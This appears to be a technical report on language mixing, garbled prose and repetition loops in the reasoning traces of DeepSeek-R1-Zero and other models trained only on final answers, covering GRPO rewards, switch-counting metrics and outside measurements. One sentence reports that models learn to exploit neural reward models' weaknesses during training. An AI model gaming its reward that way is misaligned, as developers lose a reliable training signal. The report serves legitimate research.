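# Language mixing and unreadable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and open models trained on final answers

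## How answer-only training works and how unreadable reasoning is counted

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It writes out long reasoning before it answers questions in mathematics, coding or science. DeepSeek trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. The training rewarded only a correct final answer and a simple layout, not the wording of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reported that the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. Other researchers have since looked for the same faults in R1-Zero and in open models with similar training. Their results sometimes disagree, partly because they did not all count the same thing.

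### From base model to RL-Zero

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). In sampling, a "temperature" setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, where it is trained to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

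A base model continues documents, so it does not reliably answer a question and then stop. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) set aside their own figures for DeepSeek-V3-Base because it rambled into irrelevant material and often failed to end its responses. Developers usually fix this in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on curated example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards responses that people prefer. Both steps shape wording as well as content. Li and colleagues point out that the examples are mostly in one language so that people can read them, and that the preference ratings also favour monolingual answers.

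*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training methods for open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a program checks the model's answers. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a known one. It replaces the reward model normally used in human-feedback training, which is a second network that imitates human ratings. The Tulu 3 models went through RLVR after preference fine-tuning, which trains a model towards the better-rated of several responses, so they already wrote like assistants when RLVR began.

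In the RL-Zero recipe, DeepSeek skipped the earlier stages and applied RLVR directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. A fixed prompt describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer inside separate pairs of tags. The text inside the first pair is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. In each round of training, the model writes several responses to a question, a program scores each of them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's probabilities before the next batch.

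*DeepSeek-R1* describes a score with two equally weighted parts, an accuracy reward and a format reward. In mathematics, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. DeepSeek excluded proofs from the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. For code, a compiler and test cases check the answer. The format reward depends on whether the reasoning is inside its tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models at this stage because it had found that models learn to exploit the reward models' weaknesses during large-scale training. A reward model might have penalized unreadable reasoning, but under these rules a correct answer with the tags in place gets the same score whether the reasoning is in clear English or a confusing mix of two languages.

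### The advantage formula and a group of eight

The algorithm that converts scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. GRPO saves that expense by comparing responses to the same question with one another. For a group of G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

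A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage is, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, entirely a matter of how a response compares with its peers for that prompt. Every token in the response then receives this one number. The formula remains in use: *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it token by token with the same 1-or-0 rewards.

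Suppose a model answers an English question eight times, gets it right three times, and has its tags in order every time. The format reward adds the same amount to each response, so subtracting the mean removes it. The remaining rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. A right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

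| Response | Reasoning trace | Final answer | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear English | Right | +1.29 |
| 2 | Clear English | Wrong | −0.77 |
| 3 | English and Chinese | Right | +1.29 |
| 4 | Clear English | Wrong | −0.77 |
| 5 | English fragments without verbs or punctuation | Right | +1.29 |
| 6 | English and Chinese | Wrong | −0.77 |
| 7 | Clear English | Wrong | −0.77 |
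| 8 | English, one sentence repeated many times | Wrong | −0.77 |

The update raises the probability of each token in responses 1, 3 and 5, given the text that came before it, and lowers it in the other five. The Chinese words in response 3 get the same push as the English ones. So do the fragments in response 5 and the algebra between them, while the clear English of responses 2, 4 and 7 loses probability along with its mistakes. (*DeepSeekMath* also divides by the length of the response, a detail that matters for repetition.)

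This example does not show that GRPO favours mixing. The two bilingual responses total +0.52 and the four in clear English total −1.03 only because of which answers happened to be right. Had response 2 been right and response 3 wrong, the totals would have been −1.55 and +1.03. Over a long training run, the wording tends to move towards whatever accompanies correct answers, though chance also plays a large part, and nothing in the reward moves it back towards readable prose.

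The size of the advantage depends on how hard the question is. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a fraction p of correct responses, the formula reduces to √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. A single success among eight has an advantage of 2.65, about twice the figure above, so an oddly worded trace that solves a difficult problem is reinforced unusually strongly. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the rewards do not differ and the group provides no training signal.

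GRPO limits how far training moves the model in two ways. It caps the gain from changing a response's probability too far in one update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. In an RL-Zero run, that reference is at first the base model, so the penalty discourages departures from the base model's habits, whether or not they are readable. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 for R1-Zero. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a solution. Each token's advantage was then the sum of the normalised scores for the current and later steps, so tokens in one response could have different advantages. An answer-only reward cannot separate good passages from bad ones in this way.

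### Mixed languages, broken prose and loops

Reports often use "poor readability" loosely, for faults that have little to do with each other. Language mixing is the use of more than one natural language within a single trace, not counting formulas and code, and each sentence in such a trace may be perfectly good. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trace that finds in English that the least common multiple of 3, 4 and 5 is 60, goes through the multiples of 60 in Chinese, and concludes in English. A bilingual reader would have no trouble with it. A trace written entirely in a language other than the question's contains no mixing, but the person who asked may be unable to read it.

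Badly formed prose, which can occur within a single language, includes missing words, nonsense strings, sentences that do not parse and text without usable paragraphs. In a repetition loop, the model repeats the same words or sentences, often until it reaches the length limit, and each copy may be flawless. Answer-only training does not penalize a mixed or garbled trace that ends in the right answer. But a response that loops until the software cuts it off never reaches an answer, so it earns no accuracy reward and its tokens become less likely whenever other responses in the group succeed.

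DeepSeek treated repetition and language mixing as separate faults when it prepared training examples for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It collected R1-Zero traces with correct answers, then used one rule to detect repetition and another to filter out mixed languages. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the remaining traces and was instructed to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* records that DeepSeek later discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

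### Counting switches

A switch is a point in a trace where the text changes from one language to another. Li and colleagues used three measures of mixing between Chinese and English: the share of responses that contain at least one switch, the average number of switches per problem, and the non-prompt share, which is the fraction of a response's tokens in a language other than that of the question. To count switches, they first delete formulas, digits, operators and Greek letters. They then find runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters in the remaining text, and discard Latin strings that belong to mathematics: function names such as "sin" and "ln", variable names such as "ab", labels such as "ABCD", all single letters, and any string of two or three capitals. They record a switch wherever the language changes between neighbouring runs that remain.

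Take this invented trace, written in response to a Chinese question:

> 在三角形 ABC 中，sin B = 1/2，所以 B = 30°。But wait, B could also be obtuse. 所以 B = 30° 或 150°。

In English it reads: "In triangle ABC, sin B = 1/2, so B = 30°. But wait, B could also be obtuse. So B = 30° or 150°." For simplicity, each Chinese character and each Latin string counts as one token. After the exclusions, the trace has ten Chinese characters and six English words ("But", "wait", "could", "also", "be", "obtuse"), and it switches languages twice, into English and back. Without the exclusions, it has twelve Latin strings and appears to switch languages at every label and function name.

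| Measure | Mathematical strings excluded | Every Latin string counted as English |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a switch | Yes | Yes |
| Switches | 2 | 8 |
| Non-prompt share | 6 of 16 (38%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Language-consistency score | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |

Deleting the one English sentence leaves ordinary Chinese mathematics. With the exclusions, the number of switches and the non-prompt share then both fall to zero. Without them, the number of switches stays at eight and the non-prompt share is still 33%. A rule without the exclusions would therefore classify any Chinese geometry solution as heavily mixed.

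Because of the exclusions, the procedure would also miss some English in a Chinese sentence, such as "OK", which is two capitals, and "I", which is a single letter. It would not detect Russian at all, since Cyrillic letters fall outside both character ranges, and it would count most French words as English.

The last row of the table gives the language-consistency score, which DeepSeek defined as the share of a trace's words that are in the intended language. DeepSeek added it to the reward when training DeepSeek-R1, though not R1-Zero, and tracked it during a smaller training run. The invented trace scores 50%, not the 62% left after subtracting the non-prompt share from 100%, because its ten Chinese characters make six words. With real tokenisers, an English word can also add less to the count than the Chinese it replaces. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" is one token in the model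 they examined, while two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each.

Even under one rule, the measures can rank models differently. Li and colleagues gave Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer whose training included RLVR. QwQ-32B switched language on 29.2% of the problems and averaged 6.20 switches per problem, compared with 14.8% and 1.98 for the base model. Yet QwQ-32B's non-prompt share was lower, at 0.48% compared with 1.42%. Much of the gap in switches comes from response length. In a separate check, QwQ-32B's responses were over three times as long, but the average distance between switches was fairly similar, at 586 tokens compared with 668 for the base model. A bare count of switches is therefore a poor basis for comparing models whose responses differ greatly in length.

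Wang and colleagues measure language mixing by line instead of by word. They split each trace at its line breaks, run a language detector called fastText on every line, and compute the entropy of the resulting mix. Entropy is zero when all the text is in one language and grows as the languages become more numerous and more evenly balanced. A mix of 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of about 1.03 with natural logarithms. This method can handle the study's fifteen languages, which a two-alphabet rule could not, but it usually misses a single English term inside a Chinese line. They label a line "unknown" when the detector's confidence is below 0.5, and they say these lines often mix languages. Their example also averages the language proportions over a whole dataset before computing the entropy, so a model that wrote half its traces entirely in English and half entirely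 in French would have a high entropy even though no trace mixed languages.

### Length limits and readability grades

The most common proxy for repetition loops is the share of responses cut off at the length limit. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL-Zero training on many open base models, calls this share the clip ratio and tracks it separately from the length of responses that end on their own. (DeepSeek uses the same term for GRPO's cap on updates, which is unrelated.) Tracking the two separately helps explain changes in average length. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, the average rose and fell during training mainly because the share of responses that hit the limit changed, while the length of those that ended on their own hardly moved.

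That share is an imperfect sign of looping. A response may reach the token limit in the middle of sound reasoning, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a high clip ratio partly because it can handle only about 4,000 tokens. Figures from runs with different limits are not comparable unless someone has read the truncated text or searched it for repeats. Li and colleagues made a similar check by doubling the token limit until the model finished or a looping pattern appeared. Wang and colleagues left out traces that never reached an answer, which removes endless loops from their data.

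There is no comparable count for broken prose, so researchers have a person or another model grade it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade legibility from 0 to 4. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still get a 4 if the user could follow it. However, the scale does not separate language from intelligibility. A 0 means gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, and a 2 means that parts make no sense or that the trace mixes languages.

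Emmons and colleagues tested the grader by deliberately damaging good traces, for instance by encoding the text or switching to a random language every few words, and the scores dropped to half the maximum or less. Real traces from five reasoning models all averaged above 97% of the maximum. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% even though it occasionally switched to Chinese, so a near-perfect average does not rule out some language mixing. The researchers graded only responses with correct answers, so a model that looped until it reached its output limit on a tenth of its problems could have scored just as well.

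## What DeepSeek reported about R1-Zero

DeepSeek first described the faults in R1-Zero's writing in January 2025, in a preprint and in the notes released with the downloadable model. It added detail that September in the supplement to its Nature article. These descriptions are short, and DeepSeek's account of how it cleaned up the traces is in some ways more informative.

### The preprint and the model card

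In the abstract of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek praised R1-Zero's reasoning but listed two problems, "poor readability, and language mixing". DeepSeek wrote later in the paper that R1-Zero's content "is often not suitable for reading" and that its responses "may mix multiple languages or lack markdown formatting to highlight answers for users". Markdown is a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists.

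Missing markdown is a layout fault, and a response without it can still be clearly written. DeepSeek gave no examples of badly formed prose, so the preprint is weak evidence that R1-Zero had that fault. DeepSeek used "often" for content that was unsuitable for reading for any reason, and wrote only that responses "may" mix languages.

DeepSeek also used the term "language mixing" loosely. In listing R1's limitations, it applied the term to the possibility that the model might reason and respond in English to a question in neither English nor Chinese, though such a response could be entirely in English. Some of what DeepSeek called mixing in R1-Zero may likewise have been reasoning in a single language other than the question's.

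The visible text of the one R1-Zero trace in the preprint is in English and easy to follow. In it, an intermediate version of the model looks for the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation in x. After a cut in the text, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek chose the passage to show the model reconsidering its approach and shortened it in several places, so it doesn't show how readable a typical trace is.

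The model card, the description that accompanies a model's downloadable files, adds endless repetition to the problems named in the abstract. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has a copy titled *DeepSeek R1 Zero*, which lists "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing". The card for *DeepSeek-R1* has the same sentence.

The nearest remark in the preprint is that greedy decoding gave models with long reasoning "higher repetition rates", so DeepSeek tested them by sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Someone who ran R1-Zero with greedy decoding may therefore have seen more repetition than DeepSeek did in its tests.

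DeepSeek did not quantify any of these faults in the preprint. It also had a reason to stress them, because it presented them as the motive for building R1, the model it meant people to use. But it also released R1-Zero, so other researchers could check its claims.

### The training run

DeepSeek disclosed in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero's training questions were all in Chinese or English. They included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek did not report how many questions were in each language, so it is hard to tell whether R1-Zero's reasoning moved towards the language that appeared most often in training.

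In the preprint, the prompt surrounding each question is in English. If DeepSeek kept that wording for Chinese questions, the model's input for them contained both languages. The prompt does not specify a language for the reasoning. DeepSeek left out instructions about content so that it could observe how the model developed without them.

A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* said that human reading preferences are an imperfect fit for reward-based training because they are subjective. That is a better reason to leave clarity out of the reward than to leave out language consistency, since a program can easily tell Chinese characters from Latin letters. DeepSeek did reward language consistency when it trained R1.

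Reward depends less on reasoning in the multiple-choice questions, because each has only four to eight options and a model can guess correctly. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question sixteen times will be right four times on average. With four right answers, every token in those responses gets an advantage of √(0.75/0.25), or about +1.73, however the reasoning reads. Lucky guesses favour no style of writing in the long run, but they make the model's wording depend more on chance.

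The training run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek put its cost at $202,000, and the company's charts cover about 10,000 training steps. R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout, until the reasoning ran to thousands of tokens. Over the same period, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The supplement gives a higher final score, 77.9%.

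DeepSeek also applied the recipe to a smaller base model, Qwen-32B. According to the supplement, the model answered 32 questions sixteen times each at every step, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME. In the preprint, DeepSeek reported this model's test scores but not how readable its reasoning traces were. Comparing its traces with R1-Zero's would have helped to show whether R1-Zero's faults came from the recipe or from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

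During the smaller run, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy of the model with the latest version every 400 steps. It described periodic replacement as its general practice, since a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. A fixed reference would have kept pulling the wording back towards the base model's habits. With each replacement, the habits the model has acquired become part of the reference, so the penalty for differing from it limits how fast the wording drifts more than how far.

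DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection in R1-Zero's traces, though not to measure readability. Three people drew up a list of ten English words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The frequency of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

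DeepSeek interpreted the rise as growth in reflective behaviour. But the total would also rise if the traces became longer, which they did, or if the model shifted from Chinese towards English. A count of languages at the same steps would have helped separate these possibilities. No figure or table in the supplement covers the language of R1-Zero's traces, although one chart tracks language in a smaller model.

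### Cleaning the traces for R1

Before R1's reinforcement learning began, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable worked examples, which it called cold-start data. In the preprint, DeepSeek described R1-Zero's outputs as only one of several sources it had explored for this set, but the procedure in the supplement is built around them. DeepSeek gathered thousands of questions, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each at a temperature of 1.0, and filtered out traces with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. People then rewrote some traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results.

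DeepSeek says it had DeepSeek-V3 translate the reasoning to resolve language mixing. This is odd, because DeepSeek had already filtered the traces for language mixing. Either the filter let some mixed traces through, or some traces were entirely in the wrong language and so contained no mixing. In both cases, the problem was common enough for DeepSeek to address it twice.

DeepSeek's description of the procedure does not give the share of traces that failed the language filter. That share would have been a direct estimate of how often R1-Zero mixed languages, though only for traces with correct answers, sampled at a temperature DeepSeek called "relatively high".

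Lowering the temperature makes rare words much rarer. Suppose that at some point in an English trace, the model gives an English word a probability of 99% and a Chinese word 1%. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the ratio between them to the power of 1/0.6, from 99:1 to about 2,100:1, so the chance of the Chinese word falls to about 0.05%. Over a hundred such points, the chance of at least one switch falls from 63% to about 5%.

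DeepSeek's tests also used a "top-p" setting of 0.95, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. In this example, that would rule out the Chinese word. Where Chinese was already more probable, however, a lower temperature would make a switch more likely. A user with DeepSeek's test settings would therefore probably see fewer accidental switches than DeepSeek found during the clean-up, but would still see the ones the model strongly tended to make.

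The clean-up also changed the style of the reasoning. DeepSeek observed that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek preferred the first person mainly for the product, because users find such reasoning more engaging, and it acknowledged that the style might lead users to trust the model more than they should. One example from R1's later training data opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The R1-Zero trace in the preprint opens with "To solve the equation" and mostly uses "let's" and "we", though "I" appears twice. R1's chatty reasoning comes partly from this rewriting, so it doesn't reliably show what training only on final answers produces.

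After its reasoning, R1-Zero gave only the final answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also had to write a clear solution from each trace. DeepSeek instructed it to stay faithful to the reasoning and add no steps of its own. DeepSeek evidently expected another model to be able to follow the argument in the traces that passed the filters. This is only modest evidence that those traces were intelligible, because DeepSeek-V3 may have filled gaps despite the instructions. The traces that failed the filters may also have been much worse.

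The missing explanations also affect how to interpret R1-Zero's poor results on tests of human preference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better of two responses, R1-Zero had a win rate of 24.7%, compared with 87.6% for the finished R1. DeepSeek showed the judge only the text after the reasoning, which for R1-Zero was often little more than a bare answer. The gap therefore reflects how the two models present their answers, not how readable their reasoning is.

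DeepSeek wrote in the supplement that R1-Zero's raw reasoning traces "may possess potential that extends beyond the limitations of current human priors", and it did not regard them as inferior. The preprint instead emphasizes human patterns of reasoning, reporting better performance from examples designed around them.

The first intermediate version of R1, trained on the cold-start examples, scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but it scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%. DeepSeek attributed the weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. That version also started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, without R1-Zero's long training, so its lower AIME score does not show that readable traces worsen mathematical performance. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

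### Peer review and the remarks about R1

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions during peer review and added technical detail, including more about the training data. In the preprint, it had celebrated the "aha moment" as a sign of the model's growing reasoning abilities. In the supplement, it cautioned that vivid reasoning like R1's mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

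DeepSeek was more specific in the supplement about when language mixing occurs, writing that without proper control, responses may mix languages "regardless of the language used in the query". It also suggested for the first time that the mostly Chinese and English pretraining data "might be the cause" of R1-Zero's mixing, and kept that suggestion when it revised the preprint in January 2026.

Two of DeepSeek's remarks are easy to misapply to R1-Zero, but they concern R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. Its harshest description of readability, "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", refers to a checkpoint from that stage. The description appears in both the preprint and the supplement, where DeepSeek explains how it collected about 600,000 further training examples. DeepSeek also wrote of the first stage that reasoning "often exhibits language mixing", particularly when the training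 questions are in several languages.

| DeepSeek's words | Model they describe | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| "often not suitable for reading" | R1-Zero | Preprint |
| "may mix multiple languages" | R1-Zero | Preprint |
| "endless repetition" | R1-Zero | Model card |
| "often exhibits language mixing" | R1 during its first stage of reinforcement learning | Preprint |
| "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" | Checkpoint from that stage of R1 | Preprint and supplement |

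The remarks about R1 are also somewhat relevant to R1-Zero. R1's first stage began from the cleaned examples, and DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward during that stage, yet it still had to filter mixed languages out of the resulting traces. R1-Zero had neither the examples nor the reward, so its traces were probably no tidier, but DeepSeek did not publish a comparison.

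## Outside tests of the released R1-Zero model

Anyone can download R1-Zero's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but there are 671 billion of them, so few outsiders could run it on their own machines. Most had to rely on companies that host models and sell access, and hardly any of these offered R1-Zero in late January 2025, according to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). The outside evidence on R1-Zero's language consists mainly of one systematic count and a few informal impressions.

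### The count on MATH500

Li and colleagues published the count in July 2025. They used MATH500, a set of 500 high-school and early-university mathematics problems, in Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated the problems, and people reviewed and corrected the translations. The researchers ran the Qwen models on their own chips and accessed the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. All the models used greedy decoding.

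The table gives the results for the Chinese problems. QwQ-32B-Preview is an earlier release of QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-V3 is the assistant that DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3-Base with conventional fine-tuning and human-feedback training.

| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens per switch | Non-prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base model) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 668 | 1.42% |
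| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 217 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (base model) | 32.2% | 9.95 | 191 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 3,575 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 688 | 0.38% |

R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although DeepSeek had built R1 partly to cure R1-Zero's language mixing. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap. With about 500 problems, the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points for R1-Zero and 4 for R1. Those margins apply only to problems of this kind under greedy decoding. (A few DeepSeek responses are probably missing from the totals, since 54 problems out of 500 would be 10.8% and 55 would be 11.0%.)

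On the English problems, R1-Zero, R1 and Qwen2.5-32B never switched languages, and their non-prompt share was 0.00%. With only 500 problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages on most Chinese problems, did so on only 0.6% of the English ones. It averaged 0.02 switches per English problem, or one in about 150,000 tokens, and its non-prompt share rounded to zero. Only DeepSeek-V3-Base switched at all often in English, on 4.2% of the problems, with 1.51 switches per problem, one switch per 981 tokens and a non-prompt share of 1.18%.

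A person who asked R1-Zero only English mathematics questions would therefore probably have seen no Chinese in its reasoning, which may be why early users disagreed. In the Hugging Face discussion *readability and language mixing issues*, unakar said they had tried many samples and found the output "quite normal", and asked whether anyone had evidence of the faults DeepSeek described. Another user replied that they did see mixed languages. Neither gave the language of their questions, their settings or a count, so the exchange is only anecdotal.

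### Fewer switches but more English

R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of problems and averaged 0.21 switches per problem overall, so its mixed responses averaged about 1.9 switches each (0.21 / 0.109). R1's mixed responses averaged about 16 (4.39 / 0.271). Going from Chinese into English and back takes two switches, so R1-Zero's mixed responses contained about one English passage each and R1's about eight.

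Yet English made up a larger share of R1-Zero's text (0.82%) than of R1's (0.38%). In a separate measurement that cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero averaged 1,863 tokens on the Chinese problems and R1 averaged 2,413. At those lengths, R1-Zero wrote roughly 15 English tokens per problem and R1 roughly 9. If all the English was in mixed responses, the averages are as follows.

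| Average for a mixed response | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 1.9 | 16 |
| English passages | about 1 | about 8 |
| English tokens | about 140 | about 34 |
| English tokens per passage | about 140 | about 4 |

On these figures, R1-Zero rarely switched languages, but when it did, it stayed in English for about a paragraph. R1 inserted single words and short phrases into its Chinese. A bilingual reader could follow both models. Someone who reads only Chinese could probably guess what R1's insertions meant but would miss a whole step of R1-Zero's argument.

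The same totals could also have come from a few Chinese problems answered entirely in English. Such an answer contains no switch, but all its text counts towards the non-prompt share. Since 0.82% of 500 responses is about four, four such answers could account for R1-Zero's whole share. Its mixed responses might then have contained only a few English words each, and DeepSeek's clean-up procedure suggests that such responses existed. The averages cannot show which explanation is right, but a breakdown by response could, since Li and colleagues recorded the language in which each response began.

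The column for tokens per switch doesn't help either, because it mostly reflects how rare switches were. R1-Zero's figure of 7,049 is several times the length of its average response, so it must include text from the nine in ten responses that never switched. It therefore doesn't measure the length of R1-Zero's passages in one language.

Whether training on final answers left R1-Zero less consistent in language than DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally trained assistant, depends on the measure. R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and DeepSeek-V3 on 8.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with 500 problems. But the non-prompt share, which measures how much text is in the wrong language, was only 0.08% for DeepSeek-V3, a tenth of R1-Zero's.

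### The missing starting point

Comparing R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from, is the obvious way to find out whether reinforcement learning caused R1-Zero's mixing. Li and colleagues set aside the table's figures for this comparison because the base model rambled. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that training reduced mixing by two-thirds on Chinese problems, from 32.2% to 10.9%, and eliminated it on English ones.

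The figures support that decision. DeepSeek-V3-Base's mixed responses averaged about 31 switches in Chinese and 36 in English, compared with 16 for R1 in Chinese. A base model that has finished a problem may go on to write another problem, a web page or an advertisement, in any language. Switches in that text are unrelated to how the model reasons. Counting only up to the first complete answer would give a fairer baseline.

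Qwen2.5-32B is a poor substitute for DeepSeek-V3-Base because another company trained it on different data. Its 14.8% rate therefore does not indicate how often DeepSeek-V3-Base would mix languages in on-topic responses.

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the stage of training that brings on language mixing. In their comparison, models trained with RLVR generally mixed languages most, base models less, and conventionally trained assistants least. R1-Zero doesn't fit that order well. It was the only reasoning model in the comparison that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, yet it switched languages on a smaller share of Chinese problems than any of the others.

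Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary because most RLVR models also go through fine-tuning, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. R1-Zero had no fine-tuning, so comparing it with DeepSeek-V3-Base would have been the cleanest test, but there is no usable figure for the base model. The conclusion therefore rests on the other models and on a series of checkpoints from a much smaller model.

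### How far the count contradicts DeepSeek

Li and colleagues describe their result for R1-Zero and R1 as contrary to DeepSeek's claims, but it conflicts with only some of them. DeepSeek wrote in its preprint that R1-Zero's responses "may" mix languages, and a switch on about one Chinese problem in nine is consistent with that. The count does cast doubt on the idea that R1, which was trained with cleaned examples and a language reward, was more consistent than R1-Zero.

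Some of that conflict disappears under non-prompt share, by which R1 was the more consistent model. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward depended on the amount of text in each language, so it resembles non-prompt share more than a count of switches.

The reward also penalized isolated English words only slightly. A 1,000-word Chinese trace with eight separate English words has sixteen switches, about the average for R1's mixed responses, but scores 99.2% for consistency. A trace of the same length with a single 100-word English passage has only two switches but scores 90%. Training with this reward therefore penalizes long passages much more than scattered words, which fits the counts for R1. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that R1-Zero's extra English came in long passages or whole responses, and the averages do not establish that.

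DeepSeek may also have used a broader definition of mixing. Its supplement mentions a "language-mixing" filter for R1-Zero's traces but doesn't give the rule. A filter without Li and colleagues' exclusions for mathematical strings could have rejected ordinary Chinese solutions, and people who saw its output might have concluded that R1-Zero mixed languages more often than it did. Running both rules on the same traces would show how much the difference in definition matters.

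### Greedy decoding

Li and colleagues guess that greedy decoding caused the discrepancy. DeepSeek sampled its traces, so it would also have seen switches that happen only when the software draws a less probable word.

Greedy decoding alone doesn't explain why R1 switched more than R1-Zero, because Li and colleagues used it for both models. It would have to suppress more of R1-Zero's switches than of R1's, which could happen if R1-Zero had many points where English was possible but unlikely, while R1 had a few where English was the most likely choice.

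The decoding method can change which of two models appears to mix languages more. Suppose every Chinese trace from one model has ten points where an English word has a 5% chance. Greedy decoding never picks English, so none of the traces are mixed. With sampling at a temperature of 1.0, the chance of at least one English word is 1 − 0.95^10, so about 40% of traces are mixed. Suppose a quarter of another model's traces have one point where English has a 60% chance. Greedy decoding mixes all of those, which is 25% of the total, while sampling mixes only 15% of the total.

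These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published a count of how often R1-Zero switches languages at several temperatures. Such a test would only require running the same problems repeatedly, without new training. Until someone does it, greedy decoding remains a reasonable guess.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives another reason to distrust a single greedy run. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding of long reasoning produced large differences in test results between checkpoints, so for its own tests it sampled 4 to 64 answers to each question and averaged the results. The language of the answers may vary less than their accuracy, but Li and colleagues' figures for R1-Zero are not based on repeated samples.

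Repetition could also distort the non-prompt share. If R1-Zero switched to English and then began to loop, each repeated sentence would add to its English text without adding a switch. Li and colleagues checked for loops, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

### Harder questions and other languages

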